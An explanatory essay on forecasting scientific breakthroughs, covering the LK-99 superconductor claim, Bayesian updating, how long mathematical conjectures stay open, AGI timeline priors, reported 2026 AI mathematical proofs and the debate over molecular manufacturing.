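On 22 July 2023 Lee Sukbae, Kim Ji-Hoon and Kwon Young-Wan, who had worked together at a small company in Seoul, posted *The First Room-Temperature Ambient-Pressure Superconductor*. They claimed that a grey-black compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen superconducted at ordinary pressure up to at least 400 K, hotter than boiling water. They called it LK-99, after Lee, Kim and the year they began studying it. A second paper, posted a few hours later with a partly different list of authors, gave a recipe that needed only common chemicals and a furnace. The team also showed a flake with one edge raised above a magnet. Within days, Lee said publicly that Kwon had posted the first paper without permission, and a co-author of the second said that the first contained many defects. The Conversation's *Viral room temperature superconductor claims spark excitement and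 skepticism* describes wild enthusiasm online and several laboratories already trying to repeat the work.

The second week brought mixed results. On 31 July an Indian group reported in *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* (2023) that it had made the compound but saw no levitation. The same day, a theorist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory posted calculations showing that the compound's electrons had a feature sometimes associated with superconductivity. On 1 August a researcher at Huazhong University in China posted a video of a tiny flake standing up over a magnet, and it spread quickly. Another Chinese group measured very low resistance in one sample, but only below 110 K, and its instruments were too crude to distinguish that resistance from zero. A Korean committee of specialists asked the original team for a sample, but the team said the committee would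 have to wait until a journal had reviewed the work.

In the third week, researchers explained both of the striking observations. Guo, Li and Jia (2023) made flakes at Peking University that also half levitated. *Ferromagnetic half levitation of LK-99-like synthetic samples* reports that these flakes were weakly ferromagnetic, like iron. A thin ferromagnetic flake tends to line up its long side with a magnetic field, so it tips onto its edge over a magnet whose field points upward, without being lifted. When the group moved the magnet sideways under the sheet of paper that held the flake, the flake followed in little jerks, which showed that the magnet was attracting it.

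The resistance drop came from an impurity. The recipe uses lead sulfate, and some of its sulfur combines with copper to form copper sulfide. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O*, measured pure copper sulfide. As it cooled from 385.6 K to 381.5 K, its crystal structure changed and its resistivity fell by a factor of more than 2,000. The resistivity never reached zero, although the drop looks like a fall to zero on an ordinary graph. The transition temperature also differed by 13 K between warming and cooling, a sign of a structural change. A mixture of LK-99 and copper sulfide showed a similar drop near the temperature Lee's team had reported. The University of Illinois (2023) credits its chemist Prashant Jain with a similar explanation.

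By the fourth week, little doubt remained that LK-99 was not a superconductor, as the journal *Nature* reported on 16 August. Puphal, Akbar and colleagues had grown pure crystals of the compound, which were transparent and highly insulating (*Single crystal synthesis, structure, and magnetism of Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O*, 2023). Later that year, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) linked the reported anomalies to copper sulfide. Samples made with the published recipe showed the anomalies, as did copper sulfide alone, but a sample without copper sulfide showed none of them.

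People had been betting on the outcome in prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if something happens. The price of a contract serves as a rough probability. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) puts the peak in the 40s on Manifold, which uses play money, and in the 40s to 50s on Polymarket and Kalshi, which use real money. One market briefly reached 60% after the Huazhong video. By 28 August prices had fallen to between 5% and 10%, and Manifold's *Conditional on any room-temp superconductor being replicated before 2025* lists the main market at 1%. Manifold's *Will there be a popular market on a new claimed superconductor* (2023) counts more than 5,000 traders on the largest market.

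Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that the markets followed media excitement and ignored the physicists, who were mostly sceptical. We can't conclude from one failed claim that a price of 45% was too high, or from one successful reactor that Fermi's 10% was too low. Alexander's better evidence is that on Manifold, people with strong forecasting records placed the largest bets against LK-99, while people without such records placed the largest bets in favour.

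### The Dias retractions

Researchers refuted the LK-99 claim in under four weeks because anyone with a furnace could test it. Two earlier claims lasted longer. In one, published in *Nature* in October 2020, Ranga Dias's group at the University of Rochester reported that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen superconducted at 15 °C under 2.6 million atmospheres. Few laboratories can reach such pressures. The sample is also so small that the magnetic signal of the surrounding equipment swamps its own, so researchers have to subtract that background to see the sample's signal. Critics found that the group had done this in a non-standard way, and *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022, almost two years after publishing it.

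In March 2023 the group claimed in the same journal that a lutetium hydride containing some nitrogen superconducted at 21 °C and only about 10,000 atmospheres. Other laboratories could not reproduce this, most of Dias's co-authors asked for a retraction, and the journal retracted the paper that November. Investigators for the university concluded that Dias had committed research misconduct, and by November 2024 he no longer worked there. Peer review at a leading journal had been a poor guide to whether the claims were true. The retractions did not rule out such a material, since two years later another group reported superconductivity at 298 K in a different hydride.

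### How far a surprising claim should move an estimate

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the probability of a claim. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the materials that teams study seriously as room-temperature superconductors is one. Suppose also that a team has an 80% chance of publishing data as striking as those for LK-99 if its material works, and a 2% chance if it doesn't, because of an impurity, a mistake or fraud. The likelihood ratio is 40, so odds of 1 to 999 become 40 to 999, a probability of about 4%. If a levitation video is three times as likely to appear when the material is a real superconductor, it raises the probability to 11%.

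Suppose three careful laboratories then fail to find superconductivity. Because the recipe is vague, each might fail 30% of the time even if the material works, and 97% of the time if it doesn't. The three failures multiply the odds by (0.30/0.97)³, or about 0.03, and the probability drops to about 0.4%. This calculation assumes the failures are independent. If all three laboratories misread the recipe in the same way, the second and third failures add less evidence.

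Copper sulfide weakens the claim even more. The recipe produces it, and it causes a sharp drop in resistance. Once researchers know this, the probability of getting the original data from a material that isn't a superconductor rises from 2% to something like 80%, about the same as for a superconductor. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 40 to 1, and the paper is no longer evidence either way.

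The weak point of the calculation is its starting probability of one in 1,000. Someone who started from one in 150 and kept every other number would reach 45% after the paper and the video, close to where the markets peaked. Physicists in 2023 had good reasons to start lower, including a long history of claims that nobody could repeat. But they could not have calculated the right starting odds, because no theory predicts which compounds should superconduct at room temperature and ordinary pressure. For a new hydride, they can at least compare a claim with a prediction. In a field without a visible path, people can reasonably disagree about the starting odds, and their forecasts will differ as a result.

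The false-positive rate is hard to estimate too, because honest laboratories also get spurious results. Deng and colleagues recorded a drop in resistance at 172 K in one sample. They could not reproduce it, so they reported it as unresolved and claimed a record of only 151 K.

In September 1986, the same caution would have led people to give Bednorz and Müller's result a low probability, which would have been reasonable but wrong. They had a material of a kind that hardly anyone expected to superconduct, a transition temperature above the supposed limit and no proof of the Meissner effect. The cuprates differed from LK-99 in how quickly other laboratories got the same result, which nobody could have known from reading the first paper.

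### What checking costs

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that fifty laboratories each spent $100,000 of staff time and materials on LK-99, or $5 million in all. Chu estimates that the grid loses billions of dollars' worth of electricity. If a real room-temperature superconductor eventually saved $5 billion a year, getting it one month sooner would be worth about $400 million. The checking would then pay for itself if the chance that LK-99 was such a superconductor exceeded roughly 1.2%. The true threshold is higher, because the savings would begin only after years of work to turn the material into cable. It also applies to the effort as a whole rather than to each attempt, because the first few replication attempts supplied most of the information and the fiftieth added almost none.

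Investors who bought Korean and Chinese technology shares on the LK-99 news in early August could profit only if the claim was true or if they could sell to someone who still believed it. False alarms also make people less willing to trust later claims. After the Dias affair, physicists were quicker to doubt LK-99, and they were right, but a genuine discovery that month would have met the same doubts.

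Ignoring a true claim does little harm as long as someone else checks it. Laboratories that ignored the first cuprate paper lost a few months and then joined in. The harm would be greater if the recipe were secret, if only one or two groups could test it, or if the technology were dangerous and governments needed those months to prepare. In such cases, a claim with a 1% chance of being true could justify paying a few laboratories to test it at once, but not yet an expensive defence programme.

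## Unsolved mathematical problems and the arithmetic of unknown arrival dates

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that has been proposed but not yet proved or disproved. Conjectures provide the cleanest record of breakthroughs that depend on an insight. A newly discovered superconductor still takes years of work to turn into cable, but a proof needs no further development, and historians can usually date both the question and the answer. Often there is also no research tree. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Tao said in March 2026 that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics, or a link between areas that nobody has connected.

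### How long conjectures stay open

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a study that AI Impacts began in 2014 and updated in 2020. The group collected conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was settled. Because the slowest cases are still open, averaging only the solved ones would understate the typical wait. The group therefore used a Kaplan-Meier estimator, which also takes into account how long each open conjecture has lasted so far. If fifty conjectures reach the age of thirty unsolved and mathematicians settle one of them that year, the estimated share still open is multiplied by 49/50. Multiplying these yearly factors together gives the share still open at each age. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely. Bergal rounds this to about 100 years, meaning that roughly half of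 notable conjectures are still open a century after they are posed.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, worked from a Wikipedia list of about 160 conjectures and could date 144 of them, 60 solved and 84 open. The simplest model that fitted was a constant rate of 1% a year, which means an average wait of 100 years. The half-life, or the time it takes for half the conjectures to be solved, is only about 69 years under this model, because a few very long waits pull the average up.

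Both studies depend on which conjectures people remember. Bergal suspects that people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the waits look too short. Problems also become famous because they are hard, which would make the waits look too long. Hisano and Sornette think their list misses many conjectures that were solved within a few decades.

They worried more about growth in the number of mathematicians. The number of new conjectures rose by about 2% a year, close to the growth of the world's population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If far more people were working on open problems in 1990 than in 1890, a single curve mixes different rates of solving them. They concluded that this growth "essentially hides the true distribution". Curves whose hazard rate changes with a problem's age also fitted about as well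 as the exponential. So the half-life of a century is a rough figure for famous problems, and it reflects how people did mathematics in the past.

### A constant hazard

Suppose all the same that the hazard rate is the same every year, and call it h. The chance that a conjecture is still open after t years is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

With a half-life of 100 years, S(100) is one half, so h = 1 − 2^(−1/100), or about 0.7% a year. The chance of a solution within ten years is 1 − 2^(−10/100), or about 6.7%.

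As with rolls of the twenty-sided die, the wait so far doesn't change the chance of a solution in the years ahead. The chance that a conjecture unsolved for t years will stay unsolved for ten more is S(t + 10) / S(t), which equals S(10) because the t cancels. On this model, the Riemann hypothesis had a 6.7% chance of being solved within ten years when Bernhard Riemann posed it, and the same chance a century and a half later. It is therefore a mistake to treat a problem's age as a sign that the answer is either overdue or far away.

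Even specialists can make mistakes with this arithmetic. P versus NP, a problem that dates from 1971, asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In 2010 Arbesman and Courtland, writing in *New Scientist*, used the waits for 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that someone would settle it by 2024. Hisano and Sornette estimated 41%. But their rate of 1% a year gives only about 11% for the twelve years from 2012 to 2024, or about 13% with the 2% annual growth in the number of mathematicians that they also allowed for. The 1% rate gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971 to 2024, so they may have counted four decades that had already passed without a proof.

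### When the breakthrough may be impossible

Some conjectures have neither a proof nor a disproof from the accepted axioms, and some imagined technologies break a law of physics. Let f be the probability, before anyone starts looking, that a breakthrough is feasible, and let h be the hazard rate if it is. If it is infeasible, silence is certain. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that it is feasible after t years of silence:

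f(1 − h)^t / [f(1 − h)^t + (1 − f)]

Take f as 50% and h as 2%. After 50 years, (0.98)^50 is about 0.364, and the probability is 0.364 / 1.364, or 27%.

| Years of silence | Probability that it is feasible | Chance of success in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 27% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 12% | 2.1% |
| 200 | 1.7% | 0.3% |

Fifty years without a breakthrough only roughly halves the chance of one in the coming decade. Those years are even weaker evidence against feasibility if the breakthrough was always going to be hard. With the 0.7% annual hazard of a typical famous conjecture, they would leave the probability of feasibility at 41%. Anyone who concludes from a long wait that a breakthrough is impossible is assuming that someone would probably have made it by now if it were possible. Only the years in which people were seriously looking count as evidence.

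### Laplace's rule and its repair

Nobody knows h for a technology that nobody has built. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace handled this kind of ignorance by imagining someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise was unknown but the same each day, and that before any sunrise was observed, every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely.

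The same reasoning works for a breakthrough that has failed to arrive for n years. Each failure makes the high values less believable, and the average of what remains is 1/(n + 2). The chance of failing for m more years is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

and the chance of success within those years is therefore m/(n + m + 1). This chance falls as the wait gets longer, which a constant, known hazard would not do, because a long run of failures suggests that the yearly chance was low all along.

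*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's 2021 study for the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI. It defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. It counted failed years from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, usually taken as the beginning of AI research. That gives 64 failed years by 2020, and a chance of 16/81, or about 20%, of success in the 16 years to 2036.

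Davidson thinks this is much too high because the rule is too optimistic at the start. With n at zero, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten, so the people at Dartmouth should have expected to finish by 1966. The answer also depends on the length of a trial. If each trial lasts two years, the chance of success within the first decade is 83%, and if it lasts a month, 99%. The choice of unit matters less as failures accumulate (counting in months still gives 20% for 2036), but the excessive optimism at the start also makes the later forecasts too high.

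His repair is to choose the starting chance instead of accepting one half. He calls it the first-trial probability. If it is 1/N, and the forecaster updates in the same way as before, the yearly chance after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within m more years is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. With N at 300, n at 64 and m at 16, the chance is 16/379, or about 4%. With no failed years it would have been 16/315, or about 5%, so 64 years of failure barely lower the forecast of someone who never expected quick success. Davidson likewise concludes that a very low forecast for 2036 has to come mainly from a belief that the task would take hundreds or thousands of years, or from evidence outside the model.

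A forecaster therefore has to justify the choice of 1/300. Davidson based his estimate on how long comparable efforts had taken. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) lists the groups he compared, including ambitious technologies that a scientific field was openly trying to build and notable mathematical conjectures. He favours values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, which give a probability of about 1.5% to 9% by 2036. In his scheme, a first-trial probability of 1/N means roughly even odds of success within the first N years, so conjectures with a half-life of a century correspond to 1/100, the top of that range.

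The first trial is hard to identify, though. The count could also begin with the first digital computers in 1945, and a year's work by the handful of researchers in 1956 was not equivalent to a year's work by a worldwide industry. Davidson answers that the trials are a way to produce a reasonable spread of probability over the total effort needed, and that nobody has to believe in them literally. One can set the starting value by asking how likely success seemed within the first few decades. The arithmetic remains usable, but the result depends almost entirely on a judgement about which past projects resemble the new one, which Davidson himself calls highly subjective. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was about 8%, after he mixed in other ways of counting and a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. He found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

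The model also leaves out progress short of the goal. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar version will count 70 failed years instead of 64, and the estimated chance of AGI in the next 16 years will fall from 4.22% to 4.16%. A forecaster who used only this model would have slightly lowered their estimate over six years in which AI systems settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

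### The results of 2026

On 20 May 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September another OpenAI model showed that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. In October OpenAI released what Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes as solutions to, or progress on, 372 major problems.

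On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and its model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. Their proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. On 24 November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), counts it as one of the two big open problems in optimization. OpenAI solved the other on the same day.

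Hardly anyone had forecast this pace. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* and Understanding AI collect what people expected shortly beforehand.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters on the website Metaculus | July 2026 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s |
| Terence Tao | Mid-October 2026 | A proof "maybe 2050" |
| Forecasters on Metaculus | Just before the proof | A proof in 2035 |
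| Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests | Before the proof | 10% that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026 |
| Claude itself | Before the announcement | 0.05% for a proof within a 40-day window |

The Metaculus dates probably lagged behind forecasters' real views, since many forecasters don't update their numbers. But they did have news to react to. On 10 August Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt on the hypothesis during which Claude improved a longstanding result about it. That week Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to a solution. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regarded as a stepping stone. Jonathan Keating,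 a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. Tao's remark about 2050 came about ten days after the announcement. Outsiders could see progress towards the proof for roughly six weeks before it arrived.

Some longer-range forecasts are harder to score because of their resolution criteria. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that 339 experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, and about 20% by 2030. But the question required recognition by the Clay Institute, which waits at least two years after publication, so the low figure for 2030 could reflect either slow progress in mathematics or the delay before recognition. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast of 17 forecasters was December 2035. That question required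 the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result.

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster on the expert panel, gave 40% for 2030, well above his colleagues. He explains why in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He began with the discouraging base rate, which was that only one of the seven problems had been solved, though they had been open for about a century on average. He was moved most by a statement from Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind. Hassabis had said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. The Navier-Stokes result came about twenty months after the statement, though from a different company.

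A few people did better still, but it is hard to learn much from them. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet at even odds that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won $200. In July 2026 a Twitter user predicted that it would be solved on 21 November, in a post that also predicted the collapse of Gödel's theorem the following February. With enough people guessing, somebody will pick the right day. The mathematician Timothy Gowers was right about the general direction long before. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes his old prediction that computers would revolutionize pure mathematics "during the next century".

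### Counting effort instead of years

With a half-life of 117 years, the Riemann hypothesis had about a 0.6% chance of being solved in any given year. One such solution is weak evidence against the constant-hazard model, because some unlikely thing happens every year. The number of solutions is stronger evidence. If each of the 84 open conjectures on Hisano and Sornette's list had a 1% chance of being solved each year, the model would predict an average of less than one solution a year. Hindustan Times reports that AI helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems between September and late November. Most of those were less famous than the ones on Wikipedia, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

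The effort behind each calendar year changed. Davidson's framework can handle this by replacing the calendar year as its unit of trial with a 1% rise in the total years researchers have spent on the problem, or in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single system. He uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much effort the task will take, so a doubling from a small base should count as much as a doubling from a large one. When effort grows quickly, many trials fit into one year. His middle estimate for the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation.

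The same change greatly raises the chance of solving a conjecture. Suppose the half-life of 100 years was estimated over a period when total effort grew by 2% a year, or about two trials annually. A tenfold rise in effort is about 231 trials, equal to 116 years of growth at the old rate. If that rise happens in a single year, the chance of a solution in that year is 1 − 2^(−1.16), or about 55% instead of 0.7%. If effort had been growing at 4% a year, the chance would be 33%. Either way, a forecaster who kept counting years instead of trials would be far too low within months.

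Counting effort works only if the forecaster knows which effort to count. In 2020 few people would have counted a data centre's electricity use as part of the effort going into number theory. It is also not obvious that a more capable system can be treated as a larger quantity of the earlier kind. The framework can show how much a forecast should change only after someone notices that machines are doing the work.

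A shared increase in effort also makes breakthroughs arrive together. One of OpenAI's October results was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about the minimum time computers need to find settings of many switches that satisfy a list of rules. Anthropic announced a nearly identical disproof hours later. According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, both companies' models had found it on the same day, 16 October. If each company had independently had a 0.7% chance per year of finding the disproof, the chance that the second would find it on the same day as the first would have been about one in 50,000. A planner who watches ten technologies prone to sudden jumps should therefore not treat their arrivals as independent, because one improvement in research tools can raise the hazard rate of all ten.

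### Two readings of P versus NP

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Zvi reports that the odds on a real-money prediction market that someone would settle it before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week in November. He called the jump an overreaction but thought 5% had been too low.

Much of the excitement came from a related problem. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs that VP differs from VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the conjecture through the determinant and the permanent, two formulas for a square table of numbers. The formulas look almost alike, but people know a fast way to compute only the determinant. The proofs show that this difference is fundamental. They do not settle P versus NP, the corresponding question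 about computation in general, but their methods might help with it.

Scott Aaronson, a leading theoretical computer scientist, had long seen the two as related. Years earlier, in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, he called permanent versus determinant the "seemingly-easier" problem and feared that even it would need very deep ideas. Two days after that problem was solved, he wrote that he now felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof that P differs from NP was not far off. According to Root.cz, several of that week's results rest on one common framework, built on the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers with more than two dimensions). That is a reason to take his view seriously, because a method that keeps working on related problems is better evidence than many unrelated successes.

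Lance Fortnow, another prominent complexity theorist, looked at the same results and kept his old prediction. In a December 2026 blog post, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, he says he believes P differs from NP but sees no good approach to proving it, and writes, "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

Three months before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, the lack of a visible approach was a poor guide to how soon a proof would come. Fortnow has stronger grounds for pessimism about P versus NP, because theorists have proved that whole families of argument cannot settle it. Aaronson names three such barriers in his poll answers. A more popular reason for pessimism is that a proof would have to rule out infinitely many possible algorithms. In June, a reader of Computational Complexity (2026), the blog Fortnow writes with William Gasarch, objected that this can't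 be decisive, because there is a simple proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Another reader replied that ruling out every algorithm is a different task from ruling out only the fast ones.

Aaronson and Fortnow agree on the likely answer, but their agreement also deserves some doubt, because most theorists believed the exponential time hypothesis until October, and it was false. If P equals NP, no amount of computation will find a proof that they differ.

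## Molecular manufacturing, a technology set aside for lack of a path

Mathematicians kept working on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years although nobody could see a path to a proof. In contrast, most of the people who set priorities for governments and charities set aside atomically precise manufacturing, also called molecular manufacturing. Nobody had a tested way to develop it, and experts disagreed about whether it was possible. Until about 2010 it had been one of the most discussed threats to human survival, as Michael Aird observed in 2020 when he shared the GiveWell review of its risks.

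### What Drexler proposed

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would instead carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on a growing object, where it would bond. He introduced the idea to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Tiny machines would make small parts and larger machines would join them inside a "nanofactory" that might fit on a desk. The factory would work from a data file, like a 3D printer, and build with common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen.

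Drexler's targets, which GiveWell lists, include building a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours) with devices that each perform more than a million operations a second. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a single device adding a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years. To finish in 10,000 seconds, a factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. If each fitted into a cube 100 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), they would take up only about five cubic centimetres. But nobody could build that many one at a time, so the machinery would have to help make more machinery. Drexler estimates that a nanofactory a metre across could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling.

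Most of the hopes and fears about the technology come from this ability to multiply. GiveWell worries that a small group could cheaply mass-produce weapons, including new kinds of drones, or centrifuges for enriching uranium. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, think the largest benefit might be environmental, because cheap solar panels and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air could do much to solve climate change. They lean towards expecting a net benefit but reach no firm conclusion. So even a planner who was certain the technology would work wouldn't know whether to speed it up or slow it down.

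### What nature and laboratories have shown

Living cells already do a version of this. A ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order encoded in RNA. But it works in water and makes only one kind of chain, so it is weak evidence that a dry factory could make a laptop.

Laboratories can place single atoms. In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name in individual atoms, moving them with the sharp needle of a scanning tunnelling microscope. According to *A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Academy of Sciences review requested by Congress, most such experiments moved metal atoms around on smooth metal, where they stayed put only at very low temperatures. In 2004 a group in Australia removed chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and introduced single phosphorus atoms at those sites. These are slow, difficult ways of patterning a surface.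 Nobody had used them to build stiff three-dimensional machine parts, and the review committee noted that doing so would require tools that did not yet exist.

Researchers pursuing molecular manufacturing disagree about where to start. The "hard" route is to improve the microscopes. Drexler prefers the "soft" route, which is to start with proteins and folded DNA, which assemble themselves in water, and replace them step by step with stiffer materials.

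Ordinary nanotechnology is a much larger and mostly separate field. It covers almost any engineering at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometres, including work on carbon nanotubes and fine particles. According to the National Research Council, the Academy's operating arm, American agencies invested about $1.1 billion in it in 2005. Ten years later, GiveWell found no focused programme for molecular manufacturing within the government's effort, so these budgets are a poor measure of progress towards a nanofactory.

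### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, made two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. His "fat fingers" objection was that a machine would need several manipulators to control a reaction, and since these would also be made of atoms, they wouldn't all fit. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would bond to the manipulator and not come off. Drexler replied in an open letter published by the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do.

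The magazine C&EN printed their exchange in December 2003. According to the Foresight Institute, a partisan source, Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. He then objected that enzymes work in water and can't make most of the materials industry uses. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham and also a sceptic, later said that Smalley had misunderstood important parts of the proposal. Moriarty accepts that mechanical force can drive the chemistry of single atoms, but doubts that the method would work for arbitrary materials or scale up to large objects.

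Heat may be a more serious obstacle than fingers. Every part of a tiny machine jitters, and the typical size of the jitter is

x = √(kT/s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvins and s is the stiffness of the part. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would jitter by about 0.02 nanometres, which is small compared with an atom. An arm a hundred times floppier would jitter by 0.2 nanometres, about the width of an atom, and could easily miss its target. Drexler's finished factories would therefore use very stiff materials, but the soft route begins with floppy ones. Richard Jones, a physicist then at Sheffield, sees no clear way to get from one to the other, though he can't rule it out. He adds that if stiff machines turned out to work only in a cold vacuum, they would have almost no economic importance.

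### Three official verdicts

The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), written with the Royal Academy of Engineering, was the most dismissive. According to GiveWell, it discusses the idea on only two pages and reports seeing no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines are possible. It relies on the Smalley exchange, on one paper that Drexler co-wrote, and on the doubts of George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist. It also mainly criticises a free-roaming robot that copies itself, which is closer to Drexler's 1986 book than to the factories he described later.

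That book had warned of "grey goo", runaway replicators that consume the living world. The Royal Society overstated Drexler's later change of view when it said he had retracted his position. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press text about the paper in question, says manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines but still describes runaway replicators as possible under the laws of physics.

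A year later, the National Research Council published *Nanotechnology for the Intelligence Community* (2005), a report for American intelligence agencies. Its committee wrote that expert advice would help the agencies avoid investing in "science fiction", and gave nonbiological assemblers that multiply exponentially as an example. In a footnote, it defined science fiction as ideas so improbable, on known or foreseeable science, that they "do not justify investment at this time". The task statement had defined "long-term" as ten years, so the committee's judgement applied to the decade to 2015, and it was right for that decade. Whitesides sat on the committee, so its judgement was not fully independent of the British verdict.

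Foresight Institute's *NRC nanotech report to intelligence community is too near-term* objects that living things prove such systems possible, and compares the committee's view to vitalism, the old belief that life runs on special forces. The comparison is unfair, because cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves but not that people can make stiff, dry ones, let alone within ten years.

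The 2006 review, by a National Academy of Sciences committee, was the most careful of the three. The committee did not identify a specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it did not trust them to predict what a real factory could achieve, because the designs required extremely good error rates, speed and energy efficiency, and nobody had tested the key components. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it, so the designs did not amount to a research plan. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which proved right, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

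The review recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments that tested the theory. Drexler told GiveWell that the executive summary left out this recommendation and that it got little attention. Of the three verdicts, only the review's offered a way to reduce the uncertainty.

### The argument that there would be a warning

In June 2015 GiveWell published its review for the Open Philanthropy Project, which was looking for neglected causes to fund. Nick Beckstead, who had worked with Drexler at Oxford, prepared it mainly from conversations with five people.

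| Person | Position | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Drexler | Originator of the proposal | Possibly within ten years of starting a well-funded, focused programme, but otherwise not for a long time |
| Chris Phoenix | Co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | As little as ten years for a secret government project |
| Adam Marblestone | Scientist at MIT and adviser to Open Philanthropy | Serious risks extremely unlikely in the ten years from 2014 |
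| Richard Jones | Physicist and critic | A working device within a decade highly implausible, as he wrote in 2004 |
| Philip Moriarty | Physicist and critic | At best, tiny objects built atom by atom in about thirty years, and anything advanced only later |

The ten years in Drexler's and Phoenix's forecasts would start only when somebody funded a large programme, and nobody had. The critics were mostly predicting what would happen without such a programme, so the two sets of forecasts are compatible.

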